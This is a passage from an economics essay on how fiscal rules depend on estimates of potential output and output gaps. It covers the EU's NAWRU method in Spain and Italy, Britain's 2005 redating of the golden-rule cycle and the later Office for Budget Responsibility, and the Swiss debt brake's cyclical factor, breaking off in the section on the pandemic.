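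Suppose β is 0.2 and unemployment stays at 20%. While the growth of labour costs falls by one point a year, from 3% to 2% and then to 1%, the equation implies a NAWRU of 15%, five points below actual unemployment. If labour costs then keep growing at 1%, the left-hand side becomes zero and the NAWRU rises to 20%, even though the unemployed may be just as employable as the year before. Employers rarely cut wages outright, so the slowdown has to stop at some point, and a long slump then starts to look normal. The Commission's filter spreads the rise in the NAWRU over several years.

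In 2014 the Commission switched several countries to a version that uses real (inflation-adjusted) unit labour costs. In this version, slower growth in real labour costs is enough to keep the gap open, and growth does not have to keep slowing every year. To test whether this solved the problem, Gechert and colleagues ran the Commission's software on its November 2014 data for Germany, France and Spain, changing either unemployment or labour costs by one standard deviation. When they changed unemployment in the last year of the series, the NAWRU moved almost one for one. The same change in labour costs had hardly any effect.

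A permanent change in labour cost growth did affect the NAWRU estimate where the unemployment gap was wide. But even if Spain's real unit labour costs had fallen by 10% every year from 2009 to 2016, the estimate would have stayed clearly above 13%, higher than before the crisis. Gechert and colleagues conclude that actual unemployment still largely drives the estimate.

### Spain's structural unemployment, 2012–2014

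Spanish unemployment rose from 8.5% in 2006 to 25% in 2012. The Commission's estimate of structural unemployment rose from 11% to 21.7% over the same years, so the Commission treated about two-thirds of the increase as structural. On that basis, Spain had a structural deficit of 5.9% of GDP in 2012. VoxEU's *Budget balance, structural unemployment and fiscal adjustments* instead uses Okun's law, the empirical link between output and unemployment, and estimates structural unemployment at 18% and the structural deficit at 3% of GDP in 2012.

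Most of the difference comes from the unemployment estimate. At the Commission's ratio of 0.63 points of budget balance for each point of cyclical unemployment, the alternative's lower structural unemployment rate reduces the structural deficit by about 2.3 points. A slightly higher ratio accounts for most of the remaining half point. Spain would have needed an adjustment of 3% of GDP to balance its structural budget under the alternative, and almost twice as much under the Commission's estimate. A one-point structural improvement in 2013 required a deficit of 6.1% of GDP if structural unemployment kept rising in line with the Commission's figures, while under the alternative a deficit of 6.7% was enough, the same as the preliminary figure for 2012.

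The alternative estimate was steadier, so it would have required more saving in the boom and less in the slump, as the structural balance was meant to do. It put structural unemployment in 2006 at 14%, above the Commission's 11%, which turned that year's structural surplus of 1.7% into a deficit of 1.5%.

By September 2013 the national experts agreed that the method needed to change. AP's *EU to change budget calculation to ease austerity* quotes an unnamed EU official who expected "very significant" benefits for Spain and smaller ones for Ireland, Greece and Portugal. On 20 September the Commission stressed that nobody had taken a decision, according to Agence Europe's *No formal agreement yet on deficit calculations* (2013). Four days later the member states declined to adopt the change, as Agence Europe's *EU sticking with current deficit calculation method* (2013) reported. The Bruegel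 review links the refusal to a *Wall Street Journal* article that had alarmed some governments about the effect on budget policy. The economist Simon Wren-Lewis objected that the Commission would keep publishing structural deficit estimates it knew were too high.

In its next forecast, in autumn 2013, the Commission expected structural unemployment in Spain to reach 26.6% by 2015. It also expected potential output to shrink by 1.2% a year over the next two years, as The Corner's *Misteries to solve about Spain's structural unemployment* reports. Unemployment was already falling, so under this method, a labour market with more than 20% unemployment would soon have counted as tight.

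In its assessment of Spain's draft budget for 2014, the European Commission (2013) put the output gap at −5.2% for 2013 and −3.4% for 2014. It expected GDP to grow by only 0.5% in 2014 and employment to fall. The gap narrowed mainly because estimated potential output was shrinking. The semi-elasticity of the budget balance to the output gap was between 0.5 and 0.6, so Spain had to reduce its actual deficit by about one point of GDP just to keep its structural deficit unchanged.

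The member states accepted the new method early in 2014, and in May the Commission lowered its estimate of Spain's NAWRU for 2015 to 20.7%. Part of the reduction came from newer data. Orlandi's *New estimates of Phillips curves and structural unemployment in the euro area* compares the two methods on the same data from winter 2014 and obtains 26.4% with the old equation and 22.0% with the new one. If the other inputs stay the same, this difference of 4.4 points raises potential output by almost 4% and lowers the structural deficit by about 2% of GDP, equivalent to four years of adjustment at the benchmark pace. Spain also had headline deficit targets because its deficit was above 3% of GDP, so a lower structural deficit would not by itself have cancelled the planned cuts.

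Unemployment in Spain fell to about 14% by 2019 without a surge in wages. Labour market reforms may have lowered the true NAWRU by then, but it seems unlikely to have been near 26% in 2015.

### Italy's output gap, 2016–2019

Italy disputed the Commission's estimates of its output gap from about 2016 to 2019. Its economy had grown very little for years, so the Commission's method produced a low path for potential output and an estimate of almost no slack. Bruegel reports that for 2018 the Commission estimated a gap of −0.1%, the International Monetary Fund −0.9%, and the OECD and the Italian government about −1.5%. With a semi-elasticity a little above 0.5, the difference between the Commission's and the OECD's gap estimates explains nearly all of the difference between their structural deficit estimates for that year.

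| | Commission | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Spain, 2012** | | *VoxEU* |
| Structural unemployment | 21.7% | 18% |
| Structural deficit, % of GDP | 5.9 | 3 |
| Years to balance at 0.5 points a year | about 12 | 6 |
| **Italy, 2018** | | *OECD and Italian government* |
| Output gap | −0.1% | about −1.5% |
| Structural deficit, % of GDP | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Years to balance at 0.5 points a year | about 4½ | about 3 |

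The estimate of Italy's output gap also affected how fast the country had to improve its structural balance. The Commission counted a year as normal if the gap was between −1.5% and +1.5%, and in a normal year a country with debt above 60% of GDP had to improve its structural balance by more than half a percentage point of GDP. Below −1.5%, the requirement fell to half a point or less. The Italian government's estimate was right at this boundary, so a further change of a few tenths of a point could have reduced the required improvement.

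Spain and Italy were both short of a balanced structural budget on every estimate, including the alternative ones, so both still had to make some adjustment. The dispute was about how much to cut and how soon, which matters a great deal in a slump.

### The critics: estimates that make themselves true

*The performativity of potential output* (Heimberger and Kapeller, 2016) makes the most ambitious criticism. It argues that the model is "performative", meaning that it changes the economy it is supposed to measure. In a boom, high estimates of potential output make budgets look sound, so governments see no reason to save. Private debt and house prices keep rising, and the resulting growth raises the next estimate. After the crash, lower estimates make deficits look structural, so governments cut spending, output falls further, and the next estimate is lower again.

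Besides this feedback loop, *The performativity of potential output*, which covers the euro area from 1999 to 2014, finds that countries became locked into different debt paths, widening the divide between the area's core and its periphery.

If a low estimate of potential output leads to spending cuts that hold output down for years, later data will seem to confirm the estimate. The near-zero average revision for 2008–2015, which Burriel and colleagues took as a sign that the estimates had held up in the crisis, is therefore consistent with both accurate estimates and self-fulfilling ones. Economists can't tell which from revisions alone, because they would also need to know how much the cuts reduced output. Spain's experience suggests that the effect was only partial, since output recovered and the Commission later cut its estimate of the 2013 structural deficit by two-thirds.

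In 2019 the economist Robin Brooks, together with Greg Basile and the historian Adam Tooze, started a "campaign against nonsense output gaps". Italy was an obvious target because the Commission estimated that its economy was running at full potential in 2018, even though unemployment was above 10% and inflation was low. The Bruegel review quotes the journalist Matthew Dalton, who noticed that in spring 2013 the Commission put normal unemployment in the United States at 8%, above the actual rate of 7.6%. This implied that the American economy had no slack left, but by 2018 unemployment there had fallen below 4%.

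Some critics also question the method's assumptions about the business cycle. In Milton Friedman's "plucking model", output normally runs close to a ceiling, and recessions pull it down. If so, a filter that draws a trend through the middle of the data will understate slack in a slump and show overheating in good years. Paul Krugman saw this in the IMF's database, where Greece's later collapse had led to an estimate that its 2007 output was more than 10% above potential. If Friedman was right, there is further reason to doubt the most pessimistic later estimates for Ireland and Spain in 2007.

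### The Commission's defence

Marco Buti, then head of the Commission's economics department, and several colleagues publicly defended the method in 2019, and Heimberger wrote a reply. Orlandi had already made part of the case for the method during the dispute over Spain, in the Commission's quarterly report on the euro area. He separates the NAWRU from structural unemployment, which he defines narrowly as unemployment caused by labour market institutions such as taxes and benefits. In his figures, Spain's structural unemployment in this narrow sense stayed broadly stable through the crisis. The NAWRU rose because the collapse of construction left many people without work for years. A finance minister needs to know about this unemployment because it will outlast the recession and keep tax revenue low.

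Economists call such lasting damage from a slump hysteresis, and there is good evidence that it exists. Gechert and colleagues accept this but note that the Commission's model does not include hysteresis. The estimate rises with unemployment because of the statistical properties of the filter, so it would capture the right amount of damage only by coincidence. The rule also required a permanent correction of the deficit classed as structural, even though part of that deficit will fade if the rise in the NAWRU is long-lasting but not permanent.

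A stronger defence of the Commission's method is that no other estimate is clearly better. The IMF and the OECD revise their figures by about as much as the Commission does. Commission economists have also looked for alternatives. In *Structural unemployment vs. NAWRU*, Lendvai, Salto and Thum-Thysen recalculated output gaps and structural balances for twelve euro-area countries, using the narrow structural rate in place of the NAWRU.

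The Commission also made the official estimate steadier. It now pulls the NAWRU towards an "anchor", a long-run value that it derives from labour market data for all EU countries and expects the NAWRU to reach after ten years. Spain's anchor was 14.8% in autumn 2021. This method helps limit the worst swings, but estimates continued to move. Sabido Martín and Sabido Martín follow ten successive forecasts of Spain's 2017 structural deficit and find values from 2.7% to 3.6% of GDP, with the lowest and highest only a year apart, in spring 2019 and spring 2020. They would keep the structural balance as one indicator of fiscal risk but stop using it to set required adjustments.

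A common method also protects countries from political bargaining, because large countries would press for favourable estimates if the Commission could choose them freely. In 2016 the member states nevertheless allowed some judgement through a plausibility check. The Commission compares the official output gap with a range derived from other signs of the cycle, such as capacity utilisation, and may depart from the method to a limited extent when the official figure looks implausible. The check can catch absurd results like the Spanish one, but it relies on its own assumptions about which gaps are plausible. The method was not fully uniform even before 2016. When the Commission introduced a new wage equation in 2014, Germany kept the old one, partly because the two gave similar results there and partly for stability.

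### Did the bias reach actual budgets?

Two papers from the University of Pisa test whether the errors made fiscal policy more procyclical. Many earlier studies judged past budgets using revised output gaps that finance ministers did not have at the time. *A time-varying approach to assessing fiscal cyclicality* (Carnazza and Tomasone, 2025) compares results from revised and real-time figures. It covers four peripheral countries (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain) and six core countries (Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands). The revised data run from 1995 to 2019 and the real-time data from 2002 to 2019.

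The study first estimates, for each country and year, how the cyclically adjusted balance before interest payments responded to the output gap. A positive response means that the government saved in good times and spent in bad times. The study then tests whether this response changed as fiscal rules became stricter, using an index that runs from 0 for no rules to 1 for the strictest.

| Estimation technique | Periphery, revised data | Periphery, real-time data | Core, revised data | Core, real-time data |
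|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted least squares | 0.00 | −2.63 | +0.59 | 0.00 |
| Generalised least squares | −0.18 | −2.32 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Instrumental variables | −0.37 | −3.37 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

*Change in the response to the output gap when the index of fiscal rules rises from 0 to 1, for 2002–2019. Negative values mean more procyclical policy. Each figure averages up to six sets of estimates and counts statistically insignificant ones as zero.*

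In the periphery, stricter rules made little difference on revised data but made policy much more procyclical on real-time data. With output 4% below potential, a rise of 0.1 in the index is associated with an adjusted balance tighter by roughly 1% of GDP. In the core countries, the effect was close to zero or slightly countercyclical on both kinds of data. This difference fits the behaviour of the NAWRU, because unemployment rose steeply for years in the periphery but moved little in the core. Carnazza and Tomasone found a similar pattern when they extended the sample to the whole EU for 2004–2019.

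The size of the effect is uncertain, because the weighted least squares estimate for the periphery ranges from zero to −4.7 depending on the estimation window. The real-time series is also partly artificial. To isolate the effect of the NAWRU, Carnazza and Tomasone put each year's original NAWRU estimate into the autumn 2024 production function and left everything else at its revised value. Any error in the NAWRU then affects both the output gap and the adjusted balance calculated from it, so the two can be correlated even without any budget decision.

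The debt crisis is another possible explanation. Rules became stricter after 2010, just when Greece, Portugal and, to a lesser extent, Spain and Italy had trouble borrowing. These countries might have cut spending in the slump under any rules. Controlling for public debt and for shocks common to all countries removes only part of this problem. Carnazza and Tomasone also cite an opposing result from 2021, when Larch and colleagues found that governments complying with fiscal rules were less likely to run procyclical policies.

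The other paper, *Measuring time-varying fiscal cyclicality of the revenue side* (Carnazza, Lanterna and Liberati, 2025), adjusts five categories of revenue for the cycle in 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2019. Governments tended to raise income taxes, indirect taxes and social contributions in slumps and to lower them in booms. This pattern was stronger when measured with real-time output gaps, the ones the Commission published at the time. Stricter rules seemed to make total tax revenue more countercyclical on revised data but more procyclical on real-time data.

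Together with the arithmetic of the Spanish case, these results make it likely that the NAWRU pushed some governments towards badly timed tightening, but they do not establish how much of the austerity after 2010 the NAWRU caused. *Days of future past*, an earlier Pisa paper, tries to isolate the share of procyclical policy that arises because potential output depends on actual output. It uses data for 26 EU countries from 1995 to 2023 and simulations in which only long-term supply factors determine potential output.

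### Potential output in the rules of 2024

In 2024 the EU replaced the annual test of the structural balance with a limit on the growth of net expenditure. Net expenditure is government spending excluding interest, the cyclical part of unemployment benefits, one-off items, spending paid for by new tax measures, and spending on EU programmes that EU funds cover. A revision to the output gap after the year is over can no longer put a government in breach of the rule.

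Potential output still helps to set the limit. For countries with debt above 60% of GDP or a deficit above 3%, the Commission first works out which structural balance before interest they need at the end of an adjustment period of four to seven years to put their debt on a downward path. It then converts the necessary improvement into a spending path:

growth of net expenditure = potential growth + inflation − (annual improvement in the structural primary balance ÷ primary expenditure as a share of GDP)

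Suppose potential growth is 1%, inflation is 2%, primary expenditure is 45% of GDP and the balance has to improve by 0.5 points a year. Net expenditure may then grow by about 1.9% a year. If true potential growth is only 0.5%, this path allows spending to grow half a point too fast each year, and the excess reaches about 0.9% of GDP after four years. An error in the initial output gap also changes the starting structural balance, and therefore the total adjustment. The rules also include a structural safeguard, which requires countries in this group to keep improving their structural primary balance until the structural deficit is no more than 1.5% of GDP.

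Carnazza and Tomasone argue that net expenditure closely resembles the old structural primary balance, because separating cyclical from other spending always requires some definition of the cycle. Carnazza and colleagues expect the procyclical problems of 1995–2019 to continue because they think the reform kept the core mechanisms of the old Pact. They are right about how the Commission sets the spending path, but their argument is weaker for the annual compliance check, where only the adjustment for unemployment benefits depends directly on an estimate of normal unemployment.

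This adjustment is small, as a rough calculation for Spain in 2012 illustrates. Spanish unemployment benefits averaged 2.3% of GDP from 2008 to 2017. If officials divided them in proportion to cyclical and structural unemployment, they would count 0.3% of GDP as cyclical using the Commission's structural unemployment rate of 21.7%, and almost 0.7% using the alternative rate of 18%. The dispute would have been over less than 0.4% of GDP, compared with about 2.3% under the structural balance.

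The larger risk now lies in the estimates the Commission uses to draw up the path. A national plan runs for four or five years, and a member state can ask for a new one only if its government changes or objective circumstances prevent it from carrying out the old one.

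## Britain's golden rule: a finance ministry that dated its own economic cycle

Spain and Italy had to argue with the Commission about their output gaps, but the fiscal rules that Gordon Brown introduced as Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister) in 1997 let the British Treasury estimate its own. In July 2005 the Treasury decided that the current economic cycle had begun two years earlier than it had thought. This added £12.5 billion of old surpluses to the total that determined whether Brown had kept his main rule, at a time when outside forecasters expected him to break it.

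### A rule that needed only dates

The golden rule allowed the government to borrow only to invest. Revenue had to cover current spending, such as salaries and benefits, on average over the economic cycle. Revenue minus current spending is the current budget balance. A second rule required public debt to stay below 40% of GDP.

Averaging over a cycle only partly avoids the problem of measuring the output gap. If booms and slumps are about equally large, their effects on the budget cancel out, so the Treasury didn't have to estimate the size of the gap in any particular year. It still had to know when the gap was zero, and Chote, Emmerson and Tetlow (2009) point out in *The fiscal rules and policy framework* that economists can't identify those moments accurately either. Their analysis appeared in the annual budget review of the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute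 that followed the rule closely.

The National Audit Office's *Audit of Assumptions for the 2008 Pre-Budget Report* (2008) describes how the Treasury dated the economic cycle. Officials looked for periods when about two dozen indicators, including business surveys of spare capacity, job vacancies and wage growth, were near their long-run averages. They treated such a period as the end of the cycle only if output also crossed its trend "decisively". The Treasury had no formula for weighing the indicators or for deciding what counted as decisive.

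### The redating of July 2005

In 2000 the Treasury thought that the economy might have completed a short cycle between early 1997 and mid-1999 and begun a new one in the financial year 1999–2000. That May, a minister told Parliament that this conclusion could "only be provisional" because output had stayed so close to trend (Hansard, 2000). The IFS still described the date as provisional in January 2003.

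On 30 June 2005 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published revised national accounts. According to HM Treasury's *2005 Pre-Budget Report* (2005), non-oil growth in 1999 was now 3.1%, compared with the 1.8% estimated in spring 2000. The revision removed the dip below trend in early 1999, and with it the short cycle. New figures for the market sector supported this, showing output above trend from the end of 1997 to early 2001. The Treasury therefore moved the start of the current cycle back to the first half of 1997.

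A small revision of the output gap has a small effect under a structural balance rule, but under the golden rule it could bring two whole budget years into the calculation, or have no effect if output stayed on the same side of its trend.

### How two more years changed the result

The balances below come from IFS (2004) for the years up to 2003–04 and from the Treasury's December 2005 report for the last two years. When the Treasury redated the cycle, it expected the cycle to end in 2005–06.

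| Financial year | Current budget balance | Running total from 1997–98 | Running total from 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | −0.2 | −0.2 | |
| 1998–99 | +1.2 | +1.0 | |
| 1999–2000 | +2.1 | +3.1 | +2.1 |
| 2000–01 | +2.1 | +5.2 | +4.2 |
| 2001–02 | +0.9 | +6.1 | +5.1 |
| 2002–03 | −1.3 | +4.8 | +3.8 |
| 2003–04 | −1.9 | +2.9 | +1.9 |
| 2004–05 | −1.7 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| 2005–06 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
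| Average per year | | +0.03 | −0.10 |

*Percent of GDP. The 2005–06 balance is an estimate made during that year.*

With the old start date, the seven balances add up to a deficit and the government breaks the rule. The two extra years add a surplus of 1.0% of GDP, which makes the total positive. Frayne (2005), in *Meeting the fiscal rules?*, repeated the calculation with the Treasury's data and found a shortfall of £2.4 billion if the cycle starts in 1999–2000 and a surplus of £10.3 billion if it starts in 1997–98. Both of her totals are about half a percent of GDP better than those in the table, probably in part because the ONS had corrected earlier years in the meantime.

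In the figures given to Parliament in May 2000, the balances for those two extra years were −0.7% and +0.9% of GDP, a combined surplus of only 0.2%. Later revisions to the budget data raised it to 1.0%. On the 2000 figures, redating the cycle would have added too little to cover the shortfall in the table.

Brown told the parliamentary Treasury Committee on 19 July 2005 that he would meet the rule "irrespective" of the start date. He was right according to the Treasury's forecasts at the time, since in March it had expected a margin of £6 billion even with the old date (IFS 2005). By December that margin had become a deficit, and the result with the old date later changed again.

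| Date of the estimate | Cycle starts in 1999–2000 | Cycle starts in 1997–98 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2005, Treasury | +£6bn | |
| December 2005, Frayne | −£2.4bn | +£10.3bn |
| 2006, Treasury Committee | −£1.9bn | |
| April 2007, IFS and official figures | −£3.5bn | almost +£10bn |
| November 2008 to early 2009, IFS | rule met | +£20bn |

*Cumulative current budget balance. The estimates use different price levels and, in some cases, different end dates.*

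The 2006 figure comes from Professional Adviser's *Brown would have missed golden rule*, the 2007 figures from Public Finance's *Brown meets golden rule after re-dating cycle* (2007), and the £20 billion from Tetlow's *PBR 2008 and the fiscal rules* (2008). Chote and colleagues found in 2009 that the government would have met the rule from 1999–2000 to 2005–06 after all, so the redating made no difference in the end. Frayne had found a deficit for the same seven years, so the different result can only have come from a change in the budget figures.

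### Honest correction or convenient one?

There is a good case that the new date was an honest correction. The Treasury had been calling the old date provisional for five years, since long before it needed the extra room. The ONS, not the Treasury, revised the growth figures, although it was not yet legally independent of the government, and the Treasury responded within weeks. The Birmingham Post's *Brown moves the economic goalposts* reported Brown's claim that many academic experts already preferred 1997. In *Bending the rules?*, Emmerson (2005) thought the new date looked reasonable, although he was deputy director of the IFS, which doubted that Brown would meet the rule without raising taxes or cutting spending plans. The National Audit Office approved the date in 2005 and reported in 2008 that later data had strengthened the case for it.

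The suspicion came mostly from the timing and from other changes the Treasury made in the same period. Chote and colleagues list three: it changed how it calculated the cumulative surplus, moved the start date, and left open the option of no longer counting the last year of one cycle as the first year of the next. Each change was defensible, but all three made the rule easier to meet. That is weak evidence by itself, because if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would help one time in eight.

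The Treasury also moved the end of the cycle. In December 2005, after a year of weak growth, it postponed the expected end from 2005–06 to 2008–09. By Frayne's figures, this raised the surplus only slightly, from £10.3 billion to £12.3 billion. It helped more with the next cycle, which would now begin with a forecast surplus of 0.5% of GDP instead of a deficit of 0.9%. By April 2007 the Treasury had moved the end back to 2006–07, as Public Finance reported, and in November 2008 it settled on the second half of 2006. The National Audit Office found this date reasonable but far from certain. Only about a quarter of the indicators were at their normal level in late 2006, and the first half of 2004 was also a candidate.

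Later data can show whether a date was right, and for 1997 they mostly did, but they are little evidence of motive. Judging motive would require knowing whether the Treasury would have reopened the question just as quickly if the revised data had made the rule harder to meet. Emmerson expected cynics to assume that it would not have, and the Treasury could not prove them wrong because it had not published criteria in advance that would have forced it to redate the cycle in either direction. The National Audit Office recommended in 2005 that the Treasury publish a full account of how it used the indicators, but the Treasury did not do so until November 2008.

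The auditors were also a limited safeguard, because they examined only the assumptions that the Treasury sent them. In November 2008 the Treasury asked them to check the end date of the cycle. It published a cut in its estimate of trend output at the same time, which Tetlow puts at 4% of GDP, but did not ask them to check it. The auditors expected to examine the cut the following spring.

The argument over dates also drew attention away from a much larger error. According to The Independent, Treasury forecasts had implied a surplus of almost £120 billion for the cycle from 1999–2000 to 2005–06. Nearly all of it was gone by 2005, partly because Brown chose to spend more and partly because tax revenue, especially from the financial sector, fell short. The lost surplus was almost ten times what the redating added. Although the Treasury had deliberately assumed trend growth a quarter of a percentage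 point below its best estimate, its budget forecasts were too optimistic almost every time from 2001 onwards.

Emmerson also objected to the rule itself. New data about 1999 could decide whether the government had complied, even though they did not change how much it owed or was likely to borrow in 2005. A surplus in 1998–99 allowed the government to run a deficit seven years later. He would have judged the government by whether its future revenue was likely to cover its future current spending.

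### Suspension in 2008

The government suspended both rules in November 2008. Brown's successor, Alistair Darling, replaced them with a temporary rule that required the cyclically adjusted current budget to improve every year after the recession until it balanced. In the middle of a financial crisis, the government had replaced a rule that required only the dates of the cycle with one that required the size of the output gap. Tetlow calculated that the government's forecasts implied a cumulative current deficit of £296 billion over the new cycle, from 2006 to 2014.

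Chote and colleagues thought it was sensible to suspend the rules. Even if the public finances had developed as the Treasury expected in 2002, keeping to the rules would have required severe tax rises or spending cuts in a recession. They thought the rules had stopped constraining the government earlier, when people lost confidence in them. They cite a *Financial Times* survey from the start of 2007 in which almost no independent economists still used the rules to judge the public finances.

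### Moving the estimate to the Office for Budget Responsibility

After the redating, the opposition parties, the IFS and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research all called for an independent judge (Thornton, 2005, *How Brown bent his Golden Rule*). Emmerson suggested the Bank of England for the role. The Treasury refused. John Cunliffe, its head of macroeconomic policy, told members of Parliament that it could not "outsource" parts of tax and spending policy, and the ministry argued that doing so would weaken democratic accountability (The Independent, *Treasury rejects calls to outsource spending policy*). That argument is fair for decisions on taxes and spending, but weaker for judging whether output was above trend in 1999, a task voters can hardly be said to have delegated to the Chancellor.

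The coalition government that took office in 2010 created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), a fiscal council that produces the official economic and budget forecasts. The new fiscal target was a balanced current budget, adjusted for the cycle, at the end of a five-year forecast. A finance minister who could choose the output gap estimate could have appeared to meet that target, so it made sense to take the estimate away from the Treasury. Robert Chote, who as director of the IFS had complained that the Treasury could "mark its own exam paper", led the OBR for its first decade. The OBR is a permanent body that makes the whole forecast itself, unlike the expert panels that Chile consults.

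### More accurate, or only more trusted?

Independence removes a motive for error, but British output gap estimates have been badly wrong for other reasons. *UK inflation in the 1970s and 1980s*, a Bank of England working paper, finds that in the 1970s policy-makers believed output was more than seven percentage points further below potential than later estimates showed. In the 1980s the average error was more than five points, which the paper attributes to revised GDP figures and wrong estimates of potential output. The OBR uses GDP figures from the same statistical office, the ONS, and faces the same end-point problem. Part of its 2018 *Forecast evaluation* discussed ONS revisions to growth since 2010, particularly for 2012.

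The IFS's forecasts before the crisis are a useful test of whether an independent estimate would have done better, because the institute had no reason to flatter the government. In January 2008 its researchers thought the Treasury's borrowing forecasts were a little optimistic. *The new fiscal framework*, a later IFS assessment, reports that the structural hole they had identified was only about one-tenth of the size economists later estimated. An independent estimate would have been more cautious than the Treasury's in 2008, but it would have missed most of the problem.

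The OBR has made large revisions of its own. In November 2011 it lowered its estimate of potential output, which raised the estimated structural deficit, and the government extended its planned spending cuts by two years. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, after more than a decade of predicting productivity recoveries that mostly did not happen. Productivity is the main source of growth in potential output, so for years the OBR was too optimistic about the quantity that matters most for long-run budgets. Its short-term budget forecasts can also be far off. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2026) shows that borrowing in 2024–25 differed greatly from the OBR's March 2024 forecast, though a general election and a new government's budget came in between.

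None of these figures directly measures how far the OBR's output gaps have moved after publication, and a fair comparison with the Treasury would be difficult because the Treasury's period ended in a financial crisis and the OBR's includes a pandemic. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think that independence made the estimates much more accurate. Independence did give critics less reason to suspect that the government arranged a revision in its favour, though they can still say the estimate is wrong. The 2011 and 2025 revisions both made the Chancellor's job harder, which is the kind of evidence of impartiality that was missing in 2005.

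Chancellors kept the power to change the rules and have used it often. The Economics Observatory's *What are fiscal rules and how have they worked in the UK?* cites an Institute for Government finding that Britain has had nine sets of fiscal rules since 1997 and has changed its targets more often than any other country. The version adopted in 2024 requires a balanced current budget without adjusting for the cycle, so the OBR's estimate of today's output gap no longer enters the target directly. The OBR's forecast of potential output still matters because it largely determines the tax revenue the government can expect in the target year.

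## Switzerland and Germany: fixing the formula in advance

Unlike Brown's Treasury, Switzerland and Germany wrote down most of the calculation before anyone knew which result would suit the government. This leaves officials little to decide unless they change the formula, which both countries have done since 2020.

### The Swiss spending ceiling

In a referendum in 2001, 85% of voters approved a "debt brake" for the Swiss federal budget, which first applied in 2003. The constitution requires the federal government to balance its spending and revenue over time. Each budget has to stay below a ceiling:

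spending ceiling = expected revenue × cyclical factor

cyclical factor = trend GDP ÷ expected GDP

Trend GDP is the Swiss name for potential output, and both GDP figures are in real terms. The factor is above 1 in a slump, so the government may spend more than it collects, and below 1 in a boom, so the government has to run a surplus. If revenue moves in proportion to GDP, the changes in revenue and in the factor cancel out, and the ceiling follows trend GDP.

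In its August 2025 budget proposal, *Botschaft zum Voranschlag 2026 mit integriertem Aufgaben- und Finanzplan 2027–2029* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2025), the Swiss government expected ordinary revenue of 89,624 million francs in 2026. Multiplying this by a factor of 1.008 gave a spending ceiling of 90,341 million, which allowed a deficit of 717 million. The government planned to spend 90,232 million, about 108 million below the ceiling. Six months earlier, the federal finance administration had published a different forecast for the same year in *Aktualisierte Haushaltszahlen 2026–2028* (EFV, 2025).

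| Figures for 2026 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ordinary revenue | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| Cyclical factor | 1.004 | 1.008 |
| Spending ceiling | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Permitted deficit | about 0.4 | 0.7 |

*Billions of Swiss francs, except for the factor.*

Expected revenue fell by half a billion francs, but the higher factor offset most of the drop, so the ceiling hardly moved. A plain balanced-budget rule would have required cuts of half a billion francs as the outlook worsened.

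An error in trend GDP also matters less than under the EU rules. If the estimate is 1% too high, the ceiling is also 1% too high, which is about 900 million francs. That is only 0.1% of Swiss GDP, because federal revenue is small relative to the economy. Under the EU rules, which cover the whole government sector, the same error would change the structural balance by 0.5% of GDP at a semi-elasticity of 0.5.

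After each year ends, officials recalculate the ceiling from the final accounts and record the difference between the new ceiling and actual spending in a compensation account. The factor for 2025 was 1.006 in the budget, but EFV's *Volkswirtschaftliche Eckwerte für die Finanzplanung* (2026) gives 1.003. If revenue is held at the budgeted level, this revision halves the permitted deficit, from 512 million francs to about 256 million. As elsewhere, a revision can therefore turn compliance into overspending, but in Switzerland the excess is charged to an account that held 20 billion francs at the end of 2024.

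### A filter that trusts the latest year less

Officials first calculated trend GDP with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, using annual data and λ = 100. The end-point problem was especially serious for this rule because it uses only the last value of the trend. Pierre-Alain Bruchez, an economist at the finance administration, proposed a remedy in August 2003, in a working paper that EFV (2024) lists as *A modification of the HP Filter aiming at reducing the end point bias*. The government used the modified filter from 2004 until it changed the method in 2022.

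The Swiss modification gives the newest observations less weight, as the economist Klaus Neusser explains in an expert opinion for the government. In the invented series 100, 102, 104, 106, 113, the ordinary filter puts the output gap in the last year at 1.8%. If the first and last years count one-third as much as the middle year, and their neighbours two-thirds as much, the estimate rises to 2.5%. Such a filter treats more of a sudden jump as a boom, so the fiscal rule requires a larger surplus.

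Schmassmann, Bruchez and Wiedmer (2020), in *Analyse alternativer Verfahren zur Berechnung des Konjunkturfaktors*, tested the filters on 500 artificial economies with known potential output. The ordinary filter came much closer to true potential output than the modified one, although the ranking of methods changed with the assumptions. The ordinary filter's real-time estimates also needed smaller revisions later. Schmassmann and colleagues, who worked for the finance administration, still preferred the modified filter for the debt brake because it produces a smoother trend and therefore a steadier spending ceiling. They wrote that the modified filter's inaccuracy would be decisive if the purpose were to analyse the business cycle.

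Peter Stalder, who reviewed their analysis, did not share this view of what the estimate is for. In *Gutachten zum Bericht*, he argues that the rule's success depends on a realistic estimate of potential output (Stalder 2021).

### The case for leaving nothing to judgement

Schmassmann and colleagues also set out the argument for a simple formula. The finance administration could not steer the modified filter's result, because λ and the 24-year data window had stayed the same since 2004. The federal statistical office supplied the past GDP figures, and a group of federal experts, in which the finance administration had only a small minority, supplied the forecasts for the current year and the budget year. Anyone outside government could repeat the calculation and notice an unannounced change.

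They rejected the usual remedy for the end-point problem, which is to extend the series with forecasts for later years. Forecasts that far ahead are so unreliable that an official could skew them without anyone being able to show it.

A production function has more adjustable parts than a filter. For example, someone has to decide when the trend growth of productivity has changed, which is hard to recognise at the time. Even an honest decision can look suspicious if it lets the government spend more. A fiscal council could vouch for such decisions, but Schmassmann and colleagues preferred a method with little room for manipulation over reliance on a council's credibility. Bruchez was defending his own filter here, though the British experience supports the general point.

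### The pandemic and the change of method

The fixed formula worked badly in 2020. Forecasts that June had Swiss GDP falling by 6.2% in 2020 and growing by 4.9% in 2021. With these forecasts, the modified filter produced almost no growth in trend GDP. Output would have passed this flattened trend by 2022, and the rule would have required a surplus while the economy was still below the level it would have reached without the pandemic. *Fehlkonstruktion der Schuldenbremse*, from the Swiss trade union federation (SGB), objects more generally that in long recessions the filter counts depressed output as normal, so the rule forces the government to cut spending.

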